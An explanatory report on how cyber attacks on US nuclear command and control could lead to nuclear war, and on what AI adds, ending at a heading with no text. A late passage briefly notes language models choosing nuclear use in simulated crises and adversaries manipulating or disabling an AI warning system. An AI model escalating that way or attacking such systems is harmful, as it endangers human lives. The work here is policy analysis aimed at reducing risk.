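# Herbert Lin, James Acton and SIPRI on AI, Cyber Attack and the Risk of Nuclear War

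## What is nuclear command and control, and where could hackers reach it?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, computers, communication links and procedures that a country's leaders use to learn of an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to their nuclear forces. Since 2018, a small group of analysts has argued that a cyber attack on these systems could start a nuclear war that nobody wanted, and that artificial intelligence (AI) may make such a war more likely.

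Herbert Lin, a physicist by training who worked for the House Armed Services Committee in the late 1980s, studies cyber policy at Stanford University. CISAC, the Stanford centre where he works, presented his *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021) as the first book on cyber risk across all of America's nuclear activities. James Acton, also a physicist, co-directs the nuclear policy programme of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and wrote the 2018 article "Escalation through Entanglement". Vincent Boulanin, Lora Saalman and Petr Topychkanov edited the volumes on AI and nuclear risk that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published in 2019 and 2020. Nearly all public detail about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) concerns the United States, and Russian or Chinese systems may work quite differently.

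### How a warning becomes an order

Lin sorts the work of NC3 into five functions, the same ones the Pentagon uses. Planning and force management go on every day. Planners prepare options for using nuclear weapons in contingencies they foresee, and improvise options for those they did not. Force management keeps the weapons and their support systems safe, secure and reliable. Cortino and Murphy (2026) point out in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that it also includes training and assigning the crews.

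Situation monitoring means watching friendly forces, hostile forces and events, and includes warning of an attack. Infrared satellites detect a missile within minutes of liftoff, and radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain then track it in flight. The US military uses both kinds of sensor because they rely on different physics, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The same fault should therefore not mislead both. The next stage is decision-making, when the president may consult advisers, commanders, allies and perhaps even the adversary. Force direction then turns the decision into an authenticated order and sends it to missile crews, bombers and submarines through a channel that must also carry orders to stop.

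By some estimates, nuclear command and control consists of about 250 separate systems, ranging from hardened satellites and flying command posts to plain telephone lines. Successive governments added them piece by piece over decades. Together, they must always let crews carry out a president's order to launch and never let anyone launch without one. These requirements are in tension, and in Lin's view the military leans towards the "always" and civilians towards the "never".

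Time pressure makes both harder. Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors indicate an incoming attack, before any warhead can land and destroy them in their silos. An intercontinental missile can reach the United States in less than thirty minutes. Detection, assessment, consultation, the decision and the transmission of the order must all fit within that time, so the president has only minutes to decide and little time to wait for more data, which might show that the alarm was false.

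### What a cyber operation can damage

A cyber operation uses computer code to spy on, disrupt or corrupt another party's computer systems. Security specialists classify the possible harm by whether it affects the secrecy of information (confidentiality), its correctness (integrity) or users' ability to get it when they need it (availability). In NC3, a breach of confidentiality might expose a president's deliberations, a breach of integrity might make a warning screen show a missile that is not there, and a loss of availability might cut a launch crew off from its commanders.

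Lin divides any cyber operation into a penetration, which gets the intruder in, and a payload, which determines what happens next. Getting in requires a route to the system and a flaw to exploit. Spies and saboteurs use the same routes and flaws, so a defender who finds an intruder cannot know the purpose until the payload runs, which matters a great deal in a crisis.

An intruder could try to break either half of the always/never rule. They could obstruct a proper order by cutting communications or making it harder for officials to prove who they are. They could also make an improper order look valid, which would be far worse and presumably far harder. Lin expects attackers seeking either result to focus on compromising and tricking the people in the chain of command.

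### From the warhead factory to the launch crew

Lin surveys what he calls the nuclear enterprise, while much of the public discussion covers only NC3. The enterprise is everything connected with nuclear weapons: the warheads and their production, the missiles, aircraft and submarines, and NC3 itself. His survey appears in the book and, more briefly, in *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, a June 2021 essay for the Texas National Security Review.

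One possible target is the computers used to assess and make warheads. The United States has built no entirely new nuclear explosive since the Cold War and observes a voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. Scientists therefore use old test data, non-nuclear experiments and, above all, computer simulation to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. Somebody who secretly altered the simulation codes or their databases could lead scientists to trust a defective weapon or doubt a sound one. An insider with all the right clearances would be the hardest attacker to guard against, and Lin says the laboratories take that threat very seriously. Computers also control the machine tools that shape a warhead's high-explosive parts to very fine tolerances. Corrupted instructions could make those parts slightly wrong, but the danger looks modest because inspectors would probably catch the faults.

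Aircraft, missiles and submarines depend on software for almost everything they do. The F-35 fighter, which is to take over the nuclear role of older jets in NATO, needs at least 8 million lines of code. Lin's examples of failure include a bomber that cannot take off because its computers keep rebooting, and a submarine that becomes noisier, and so easier to find, after a small unauthorised change to a program. The Pentagon also buys chips and code from a long chain of companies, and hackers could get in through any of them. In the SolarWinds breach of 2020, for example, hackers reached government networks through a trusted supplier's software.

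False warning is the most feared failure in NC3, but a cyber attack could also stop sensors from detecting a real attack. Planners need large databases to coordinate bombers, tankers and missiles. An intruder who corrupted these databases gradually might also corrupt the backups before anyone noticed, and the resulting errors in a plan would appear only when it was carried out. Decision-making suffers if deliberations leak, because a president who wants to keep options open comes under more pressure once the public or foreign governments know what is being discussed. An attack, or even a glitch, could also cut leaders off from their forces.

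These are possibilities, and Lin reports no case in which a hacker caused any of them. The NC3 problems he describes are several false alarms of Soviet attack during the Cold War and a broken connection in Wyoming, and he acknowledges that no malicious cyber actor caused them.

### Why the old system was hard to hack

Despite the failures he lists, Lin accepts the view of many senior commanders that the cyber threat to the NC3 system as it stood in 2021 was "fairly minimal". His explanation is that the system was old and hardwired, and engineers had largely kept it separate from other military and civilian systems. A distant hacker has no way into a line that connects only two points and carries no other traffic. The age of the individual parts mattered less, since engineers had replaced many of them over thirty years and connected the new parts to the old wiring.

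The US is modernising the networks that NC3 runs on. Admiral Cecil Haney, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told Congress in 2014 that the command was moving from hardwired links to a network based on IP, the addressing rules of the internet. General John Hyten, a later head of the command, said in 2020 that NC3 would operate partly within Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to connect every service's sensors and weapons in one network. There are good reasons to modernise. Hyten had warned in 2019 that the old system's ability to function would become questionable within about a decade, and sharing equipment with conventional forces saves money and gives commanders a fuller picture. But modernisation also adds outside connections and ties nuclear operations to non-nuclear ones, so an attack on one may look like an attack on the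 other.

Lin worries about complexity at least as much as about connections. Users want systems that are faster, offer more options and exchange more kinds of data, and every added function means more code, more interfaces and more possible flaws. Security measures slow a project down and give users no visible benefit, so they tend to get lower priority. People also work around them. Lin says the coded locks on Minuteman III missiles were set to all zeros in the mid-1970s, an extreme case of putting the ability to launch ("always") ahead of preventing unauthorized use ("never"), though the Air Force has denied the story. Finally, a new system lacks the decades of use in which operators found and fixed the old one's faults, and more money can't replace that experience.

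The "fairly minimal" judgement is hard to verify because it comes from people who run the system and the evidence behind it is secret. Lin is wary of similar assurances. When the Department of Energy announced that the SolarWinds malware had reached only its business networks, he replied that networks organisations believe to be separate often aren't, and that careless staff can carry malware between networks that really are separate. Insiders and tampered parts can also compromise a system without a network connection. So isolation probably made the old system much harder to attack from a distance, but still left it exposed to these other risks.

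### What the testers found

The evidence is better for newer weapons that rely heavily on software. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed cybersecurity tests that the Pentagon had run on selected weapons between 2012 and 2017. Most of the weapons were still in development. The testers used fairly simple tools and routinely found flaws serious enough to threaten a weapon's mission. A team of two got into one system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third made a message appear on operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

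The operators' reactions are perhaps more worrying than the break-ins. One test team worked unnoticed for several weeks. When another rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal for it. On a third system, the intrusion alarm detected the testers, but staff had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red. In one programme, engineers had fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment.

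Lin relies on these results, which support his general point about complex software but are weaker evidence about nuclear weapons in particular. GAO kept the systems' names secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any carried nuclear weapons or belonged to NC3. Developers may also have fixed the flaws before the weapons entered service. Some programme officials objected that the testers had more information than a real enemy would. Test organisations and the National Security Agency dismissed this, since a real enemy can spend months or years on a target and one test team had 41 hours. GAO concluded that the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total.

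Many programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never been tested. They cited the security measures they had installed, but testers repeatedly defeated similar measures. This finding bears directly on the commanders' confidence in NC3.

### Fifty missiles in Wyoming

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the country's land-based force. The outage lasted nearly 45 minutes, according to Cronk (2010) in *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say*, an account from the Pentagon's press service. Security teams took several hours to check all 50 launch sites. Four days later the Air Force was still analysing the fault. Its spokesman said the likely cause was a control centre that had transmitted out of turn, and that nothing pointed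 to malice.

Investigators found that the cause was a replacement circuit card sitting an eighth of an inch short of its proper place in the slot, as Burns (2013) reported in *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world*. This jammed traffic between the missiles and the five launch control centres connected to them by buried cables. The same thing had happened in 1998, and the Air Force had never carried out some of the recommendations that followed. One recommended precaution was to lay a straightedge across the cards to check that they were level.

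This was a hardware fault, and the backups worked. The Air Force told the Associated Press (2010) that it had never lost the ability to launch, and an airborne control centre could have taken over. Lin uses the case to illustrate what an attacker might aim for, which seems fair as long as nobody takes it as evidence that an attacker could achieve it. The case does give some reason to doubt that old wiring is safe, since one badly seated card cut off contact with 50 missiles even though the cables were underground. It happened in a quiet October, so the crews could wait for an explanation. During a confrontation with Russia, somebody would have had to guess much sooner whether the cause was a fault or an attack.

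### Where modernisation stands

Lin was writing when the rebuilding had barely begun. By January 2026 it covered most of the major parts of NC3, and the Congressional Budget Office had put the cost of sustaining and modernising the system at $154 billion for 2025 to 2034. The main replacements, as the Congressional Research Service and Cortino and Murphy describe them, are these:

| In service | What it does | Replacement | Position in 2026 |
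|---|---|---|---|
| SBIRS satellites | Detect missile launches by their heat | Next-Gen OPIR satellites | First launch slipped to 2026; polar satellites due in 2028 |
| AEHF satellites | Carry hardened communications for nuclear and conventional forces | Evolved Strategic SATCOM | In development |
| E-4B aircraft | Serves as a flying command post for the president | E-4C | Due in the mid to late 2030s |
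| E-6B aircraft | Relays orders to submarines; can launch land-based missiles | E-130J, for the submarine role only | Due from the late 2020s; the Navy is extending the E-6B's life to 2038 |

The last row is relevant to the Wyoming incident because the E-6B also serves as the airborne launch centre that backed up the missiles that went silent there in 2010. The E-130J will not take over that role. The Air Force announced an industry day for a successor, "Looking Glass-Next", only in December 2025, and Congress has withheld some of the service's money until the Air Force explains how it plans to buy one.

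Plans are moving in the direction Lin predicted. Pentagon officials have discussed integrating nuclear with conventional command systems and have looked to commercial technology for future improvements. Cortino and Murphy describe a shift to "internet-like networks and digital services" that may not have been proven under the conditions of a nuclear war. It is hard to tell from public documents how much nuclear traffic already runs over such networks, so it is too early to conclude that the old protection has gone.

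Congress now requires the Pentagon to assess every year how well NC3 would withstand cyber attack. In the defence act for 2022, it also ordered an independent review of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the warning system, partly to prevent cyber-related risks from leading to unauthorised or inadvertent use of the weapons. In the act for 2024, it told the Pentagon to base its cyber defence of NC3 on actual threats.

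Sentinel, the planned successor to the Minuteman III missile, is behind schedule. The Pentagon withdrew its development approval after the programme breached a legal limit on cost growth, according to GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026). The restructuring was still under way in July, according to ExchangeMonitor's *GAO* (2026), a trade-press report on GAO's annual review. Minuteman III, which has been on alert for 55 years according to Davis's testimony for Air Force Global Strike Command, will have to serve longer. For now, that probably keeps part of the force on the old buried cables, which are difficult to hack but can fail on their own, as the crews in Wyoming discovered.

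## How could a cyber attack on these systems lead to nuclear war?

If the United States had lost contact with the Wyoming missiles during a war with Russia, most of the danger would have come from how American leaders reacted. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, distinguishes three ways such an event could lead to nuclear use.

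In deliberate escalation, leaders choose to use nuclear weapons to gain an advantage or avoid defeat. A cyber attack might tempt them to strike first if they believed it had removed the enemy's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In inadvertent escalation, non-nuclear operations have unintended effects that lead a state to decide to use nuclear weapons, for instance because it mistakes a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one. Accidental use is nuclear use that no authorised leader chose. It could follow from a misunderstood order or a failed safety device, and it becomes more likely when a government that fears hackers puts its forces on high alert or lets junior commanders launch.

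Analysts sometimes classify the same case differently. If a government fires first because it no longer trusts its command system, Schneider counts that as deliberate. Acton would call it inadvertent if the operations that frightened the government weren't meant to escalate the war.

### Blinding the early-warning satellites

In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) concentrates on inadvertent escalation. Nuclear and non-nuclear forces are entangled when they share systems, or when non-nuclear weapons can threaten nuclear systems. His main example is the American early-warning system, which is dual-use. Its satellites watch for a nuclear attack on the United States, but they also detect non-nuclear missiles fired at targets in Europe or Asia, which gives local missile defences time to prepare.

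Suppose Russia and NATO are fighting a conventional war in Europe. Russian commanders want their non-nuclear missiles to get past NATO's defences, so they attack the satellites. Officials in Washington see the satellites failing but do not know the motive. An enemy planning a nuclear attack would also want to weaken American missile defences first. "It looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war," Acton said in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*. He calls this misinterpreted warning. The United States might respond with nuclear weapons, since its 2018 nuclear policy explicitly kept that option open for non-nuclear attacks on NC3. Or it might only threaten to, which could itself escalate the war.

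In crisis instability, an older idea, a government that fears losing its nuclear weapons to an enemy attack may feel pressure to use them first, whether or not the fear is well founded. Acton thinks a limited strike, meant to terrify the opponent into backing down, is more likely than an all-out attack. A frightened government might also issue threats or disperse its mobile missiles, which would raise the odds of nuclear use later. In the satellite example, American leaders would feel this pressure only weakly. Losing the satellites would make launch on warning harder, leaving missiles in silos more exposed, but submarines at sea could still retaliate. The fear is much stronger in Russia and China, so crisis instability is a bigger worry if American forces attack Russian or Chinese warning systems.

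Acton also describes a different fear, which he calls the damage-limitation window. The United States openly plans to reduce the harm it would suffer in a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons before launch and intercepting the rest. Both tasks depend on sensors and communications. As the satellites fail, American leaders might worry that they will have lost the chance to limit damage by the time the war turns nuclear, and might feel pressure to act while they still can. Acton later added a preface because readers could take him to mean such operations would work. He believes they would almost certainly fail against Russia or China, but that leaders may not fully understand this and may be reluctant to give up the option.

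The early steps of the example are fairly solid. The satellites do serve both purposes, and an enemy in a conventional war would have good military reasons to attack them. But the argument also depends on how a president would interpret the attack, which is much harder to know.

### What is different about hacking

An attacker could blind a satellite with a missile or a laser. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), Acton finds that cyber weapons create three new ways for a state to conclude wrongly that its nuclear forces are under attack.

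The victim of a cyber intrusion may mistake spying for an attack. Nuclear-armed states have good reason to watch each other's forces in a crisis, if only to check that nobody is preparing to launch. Working out what a piece of malware can do takes time, perhaps more than leaders have. Even if analysts establish that it can only spy, the intruder could use the same opening to install more harmful malware. Finding spyware in a command network is also alarming in itself because it shows the state that some of its defences have failed, whereas a state usually can't tell whether its camouflage has fooled a satellite.

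Malware may also spread further than the attacker intended. Its spread is harder to estimate than the chance that a bomb will hit the building next door, because planners need detailed knowledge of the enemy's networks and everything connected to them, and can rarely test the code on the real target. Malware aimed at a purely conventional network could therefore end up in a nuclear one. Shared equipment makes this more likely, and Acton notes that every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons.

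Finally, the victim may blame the wrong country. In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, officials discovered that somebody had hacked into military networks. They assumed Iraq was responsible. The hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to penetrate American nuclear systems, so a president in a confrontation with one of them might well blame it for another's intrusion.

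A state might even mistake an ordinary malfunction for a cyber attack. If its leaders believe an enemy can attack without leaving a trace, finding no evidence of an intruder won't reassure them. A false warning of incoming missiles is disproved when none land, but no comparable event would disprove a false suspicion of hacking.

Acton doubts that anyone could build a cyber "kill switch" that permanently shut down a rival's nuclear command. States have several overlapping systems and, given time, could find ways to send orders without electronics. At best, an attacker would get a "pause button". But escalation depends on what the target fears, and experts disagree about that. Acton cites three Russian specialists, including Petr Topychkanov, later one of SIPRI's editors, who judged Russia's nuclear command system too isolated for hackers to reach. Another Russian scholar, Sergey Rogov, called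 cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats because they might paralyse the whole system.

The fear can also do harm in peacetime. A government worried about hackers might remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised launches, in case an enemy uses them to block an authorised one. It might also give more officers the power to launch without orders from the top. Either step would make retaliation more certain, but it would also make accidental or unauthorised use more likely.

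### Advantages that only work in secret

In Acton's cases the victim notices something and misreads it. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, political scientists who are generally sceptical about cyberwar, worry more about attacks the victim never notices. Their *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, a 2016 manuscript published in 2017, starts from a difference between nuclear and cyber weapons. A state can show off its nuclear missiles without making them less useful, because an enemy can do little to stop them. Showing them makes deterrence work, since each side can see what it would lose in a war. A cyber weapon, however, depends on a flaw the victim hasn't found, so revealing the weapon allows the victim to fix the flaw.

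Suppose two countries are in a crisis, and country A has secretly found a way to disable country B's nuclear command. A believes it would win a confrontation and B believes its deterrent still works, so neither sees a reason to back down. A could correct B's belief by proving what it can do, but it would then lose the advantage. Because they disagree about who is stronger, they fail to reach a peaceful bargain that both would have accepted with full information. A is also under pressure to use its cyber weapon soon, before B finds the flaw or changes its software.

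Gartzke and Lindsay point out that discovering a cyber attack might help, because a country that learns its position is weaker than it thought may decide to compromise. This contradicts the usual assumption that a state under attack will lash out.

They also have some evidence that governments want such capabilities. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents on an American Cold War programme called CANOPY WING, which reportedly included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to send false orders in computer-simulated voices. The details are sketchy, but the plan apparently relied on jamming and physical strikes. Hackers could now attempt many of the same tasks. The plan would have made sense only as the opening of a larger strike, since the enemy would eventually recover.

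Lin's *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* describes a case in which the attacker chooses to reveal its sabotage. Country A uses country B's suppliers to plant malware or faulty hardware in some of B's nuclear missiles, aircraft or submarines. As a crisis worsens, A announces this, gives B enough clues to find a few of the flaws, and says it has done the same to many more weapons. A gives up those few flaws to make the larger claim believable, but B has no quick way to check it, and A could be bluffing. Lin leaves open whether B would back down or decide to act while some of its weapons still work.

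In another of his scenarios, a false story on social media could influence a launch decision without anyone attacking the nuclear systems. Leaders have intelligence services, but they also read social media, where short, unverified messages provoke emotion more than thought. People under stress tend to fall back on fast, intuitive judgement. If a false story is spreading online while a president has minutes to decide whether to launch on warning, it may shape how he or she reads an ambiguous radar signal. A hostile government could spread such a story far more easily than it could break into NC3, though the effect on the president's decision would be very hard to predict.

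### Would anyone actually launch?

Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, believe that writers on entanglement skip the hardest step, which is explaining why a leader who fears for the country's nuclear forces would choose to start a nuclear war. In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (2021), they argue that "use it or lose it" is a false dilemma, because the leader could instead negotiate, surrender, fight on with conventional weapons, send submarines to sea or hide mobile missiles. Firing first at a country that can retaliate would invite the attack the leader feared. A limited strike would be little better, because it frightens an enemy through the threat of more to follow, and a state with vulnerable forces can't make that threat convincingly.

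They also cite past conflicts that involved nuclear-capable weapons but did not go nuclear. Soviet fighters fought nuclear-capable American bombers during the Korean War. In 1991 the United States and its allies wrecked Iraq's command system, using bombers and cruise missiles that could have carried nuclear warheads, and Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons. India flew nuclear-capable Mirage jets against Pakistani forces in 1999 and against targets in Pakistan in 2019.

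This is a serious challenge to the crisis instability argument. Acton says more about the pressures on a frightened government than about why it would choose a nuclear strike over its other options. He does allow for lesser steps, such as making threats or dispersing forces. Kroenig and Massa also list these steps, but as alternatives to nuclear war, whereas Acton thinks they could lead to it.

The objection has less force against misinterpreted warning, which doesn't require anyone to fear losing their weapons. American leaders could be confident that their submarines would survive and still believe that a Russian nuclear attack was coming. Kroenig and Massa ask whether any serious analyst would want a president to respond to Russian bomber patrols with a nuclear strike. Surely none would, but a peacetime patrol is much less alarming than losing warning satellites in the middle of a war.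 Their historical cases mostly involve aircraft and missiles that could have carried nuclear weapons but did not. They acknowledge that nobody has yet made a blinding attack on the command system of a nuclear-armed state, and that nuclear powers have never fought a large war with each other.

Kroenig and Massa also suggest that entanglement may keep the peace. If leaders believe that attacking dual-use systems could start a nuclear war, they may leave those systems alone, and China may be placing nuclear and conventional missiles together for this reason. Some deterrence of this kind seems plausible, but it only works on an attacker who knows that a system is dual-use and foresees how the victim will react. It can't prevent the cases that worry Acton most, in which the people running an operation think it is harmless or their malware ends up somewhere they didn't intend. The suggestion is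 also hard to reconcile with Kroenig and Massa's advice that Washington can go on targeting such systems with little fear of nuclear escalation, because the deterrent effect would disappear if every government took that advice.

The record of cyber operations is also reassuring but limited. Schneider reviews large collections of past cases, studies of hacking in conventional wars, wargames and survey experiments, which suggest that cyber operations don't make crises more violent and sometimes calm them. Researchers have offered several explanations: the physical damage is usually small, hacking provokes less emotion than open force, and break-ins are hard to prepare and maintain. A Cato Institute paper agreed that cyber operations had not led to escalation, but warned that the Trump administration's more aggressive policy might change that.

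So leaders do not generally escalate when they are hacked, but none of this evidence comes from a real attack on NC3 during a war between nuclear powers. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines how Chinese and American leaders and militaries approach cyber conflict, particularly the practice of breaking into networks to prepare for later attacks. It makes the modest and probably fair claim that the risk of inadvertent escalation in a future crisis between the two countries "cannot be dismissed".

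### What 115 teams did in a wargame

With no real cases to study, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a wargame, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. Its 580 players took part online and in several countries, at universities, military colleges and a nuclear weapons laboratory. Each of the 115 teams had four to six players, who acted as the cabinet of an invented nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario the neighbour stirred up an uprising and seized a border region. In the second it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first.

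The researchers randomly varied two things. Some teams had an exploit, a way into the enemy's NC3 that would probably succeed in cutting off its ability to launch. Some learned that the enemy had the same kind of access to theirs. This produced four groups:

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
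| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only 9% did in the second. The teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to go on alert in the second scenario, although they should have been the most dangerous if fear drove leaders to strike first. Many of their players said the vulnerability had made them more cautious, and some doubted that their weapons would work at all.

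The exploit had the opposite effect. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams that had only an exploit used it, as did 92% of those that also had a vulnerability, so fear of retaliation in kind deterred very few. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Of 43 teams that planned to disable the enemy's nuclear forces, 39 included a cyber attack on its NC3, and about half of these combined it with other kinds of attack. The researchers blame overconfidence. Players trusted the exploit and played down the vulnerability, even though they had read almost the same cautious wording about both.

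Vulnerable teams also created risks. Several tried to protect their deterrent by automating retaliation or giving lower commanders launch authority. One told those commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on its NC3, even if no nuclear weapon had gone off. A glitch like the one in Wyoming could be very dangerous under such orders.

These results count against crisis instability and fit Gartzke and Lindsay fairly well, because the side with the secret advantage grew bolder and the side that knew about its weakness held back. But the game has clear limits. Teams faced no live opponent and never saw the consequences of their choices. The two countries were equally strong, so the game doesn't show how a much weaker state such as North Korea would behave. The researchers deliberately gave players an implausibly powerful exploit, and only about one player in six claimed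 nuclear expertise. The percentages for nuclear use represent only a handful of teams. Most importantly, players learned about their vulnerability from a briefing sheet and never had to decide what a dead satellite or a strange piece of code meant, so the game provides little evidence about how warnings might be misinterpreted.

### Which networks are most dangerous?

Schneider's 2026 article tries to explain why some systems would be riskier than others. She looks at the shape of a network. A centralised one has a few large hubs with few paths between them. It is efficient and easy to control, but losing one hub can bring down the rest. A dispersed network, like the internet, has many small nodes and many paths, and keeps working after it loses a lot of them. She combines this with whether nuclear and conventional systems are entangled:

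| | Centralised network | Dispersed network |
|---|---|---|
| **Entangled** | Highest chance of inadvertent escalation | Highest chance of accidental use |
| **Separate** | Highest chance of deliberate escalation | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

An attacker who knows that a hub is purely nuclear, and that its owner can't do without it, may be confident enough to strike first. If the hub also runs conventional operations, an attacker may target it for ordinary military reasons and frighten its owner into using nuclear weapons. In a dispersed, entangled network, no single attack does much damage, but the system is so complicated that nobody can be sure what a small fault will do.

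Real nuclear forces mix these types. Early warning once relied on a few satellites that did little else. Modern militaries have many more sensors, which pass their data to a few processing centres. Schneider therefore thinks that hacking one sensor would usually achieve little, while a successful attack on a processing centre could be very destabilising. She makes an exception for sensors that are the only source of a warning. The satellites Acton discusses may fit this description in the first minutes of a missile's flight, before radars can detect it.

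Command posts are the targets most likely to tempt a state into a deliberate first strike, but they are extremely hard to reach. Schneider worries most about attacks that alter data, because she considers them more feasible and more likely to cause a disaster. If operators don't fully understand the algorithms that sort their data, a few false readings could make them distrust everything on their screens while forces are on alert and commanders may already have authority to launch.

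These are hypotheses from network theory, and outsiders can't test them on real nuclear networks. Wargames and Cold War false alarms provide some evidence against them, since people in both were very cautious about acting on a nuclear warning they had reason to doubt.

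## What does AI add to the danger?

During the Cold War, people who received false warnings of attack held back partly because they had reason to doubt their computers. AI could make such doubts harder to justify. It could also produce more crises in which somebody has to judge a warning quickly. Hackers could use it to attack nuclear systems, militaries could build it into those systems, and it could make conventional forces more threatening to an enemy's nuclear weapons.

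SIPRI studied these risks for two years, holding workshops in Europe, Asia and the United States and publishing volumes of essays by Euro-Atlantic, East Asian and South Asian experts. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues concluded in the final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), that AI could make nuclear rivalries more or less stable, depending on the region. Better warning may reassure both rivals if they are roughly equal, but a much weaker state may fear that the stronger side's AI threatens its ability to retaliate. They found it hard to imagine AI causing nuclear use without political tension and poor communication. They also admitted that their scenarios were speculative, since governments had published little about AI in their nuclear forces.

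### Nobody proposes giving AI the launch codes

Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), calls the idea of "giving the nuclear launch codes to ChatGPT" a misleading caricature, because nobody has seriously proposed it. At the other extreme, officials who write reports about nuclear forces almost certainly use autocomplete, which worries no one. The risk comes from uses between these extremes, where a military might have AI predict which missile parts will fail, plan a cruise missile's route, combine data from many sensors or suggest what a commander should do next. Some of these uses are much more dangerous than others, and outsiders don't know which ones any country has adopted.

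Peter W. Singer, who writes about the future of war, argues on political grounds against the launch-codes scenario in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Researchers at King's College London had found that language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time in simulated crises. Singer objects that such studies assume a leader who has handed the decision to a machine or asks one for advice. He argues that politicians trust their own judgement and wouldn't even let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, and that authoritarian leaders are still less likely to share power. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

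Singer is probably right about the launch decision, but there are some exceptions. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimetr to automate part of its retaliation. Boulanin and colleagues thought the major powers unlikely to adopt full automation, but noted that no formal agreement prevents it and that it might tempt North Korea. In Schneider's wargame, some teams that knew their command system was vulnerable turned to automated retaliation.

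He also says little about what happens before the decision. A president who would never let a computer decide whether to go to war might still go to war because of information from a computer.

### AI inside the warning system

In November 1979, somebody accidentally loaded a training tape into a working American command computer, which then reported an attack that wasn't happening. Lin thinks an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real. A realistic training tape contains the readings that a real attack would produce, so only somebody who looked beyond those readings could see the error. Having both satellites and radars, which rely on different physics, offers no protection here because a tape can imitate both. An AI that also had a direct feed from each radar might have registered that the radars were detecting nothing, but only if its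 designers had foreseen this kind of mistake.

Machine learning, the method behind most current AI, makes errors harder to trace. The system derives its own rules from examples and stores them as a vast set of numbers that people generally can't translate into reasons. Lin points out that users can recognise a bad answer only if they can check it against the truth. For a nuclear attack, the decisive check is whether warheads land, which comes too late for a government that plans to launch on warning. Developers also have no data from past nuclear wars to train the system on.

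People tend to defer too readily to a computer's conclusions, a habit known as automation bias. Lin imagines a chain of command in which software does everything from processing the first satellite reading to giving the president a confident recommendation. The president still decides, so the system technically keeps a human "in the loop", as several governments have promised to do. But the president has only the AI's output to go on, so can't easily tell whether the recommendation is sound. Lin adds that the promises don't make clear whether people must also assess the warning data or only make the final decision.

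Boulanin and colleagues write that supervision can also fail because operators trust an automated system too little and override it when it is right. In their example, the USS Vincennes, an American warship with an automated air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Operators may also lose track of what the system is doing and be unable to catch up in an emergency. They blame this for two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which American Patriot missile batteries attacked friendly forces.

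Experts at SIPRI's workshops disagreed about how much this matters for nuclear warning. They discussed a modern version of the 1983 incident in which Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, chose not to report what turned out to be a false alarm. Some feared operators would check a machine-learning system less carefully because it usually performed better than the old one. A Russian expert replied that "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time", and that states with weapons on alert would not authorise a launch on the evidence of one system. This is fairly reassuring about Russia and the United States, though two AI systems trained on similar data could make the same mistake. Other participants doubted that a poorer or more insecure state would be so careful.

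AI could also improve warning. Boulanin and colleagues expect it to make early warning faster and more reliable, which would give leaders a better picture in the few minutes they have. It could also predict equipment failures. Lin thinks it could help resolve conflicting signals more quickly, which would be very valuable if it exposed a false alarm in time. But it is hard to know when to believe an AI system, and in 2020 Boulanin and colleagues found no reliable way to test and verify the safety of machine learning.

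Any AI in a warning system is also a new target. In a June 2025 SIPRI paper on military AI, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer warn that an enemy could manipulate a system into misjudging a threat, extract secret data from it or disable it when commanders need it. Hackers can do similar harm to ordinary software, but a corrupted judgement is harder to spot when nobody can follow the system's reasoning. If the system failed during a crisis, its operators might not be able to tell a malfunction from an attack, which is the kind of confusion Acton worries about.

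### AI in the hands of hackers

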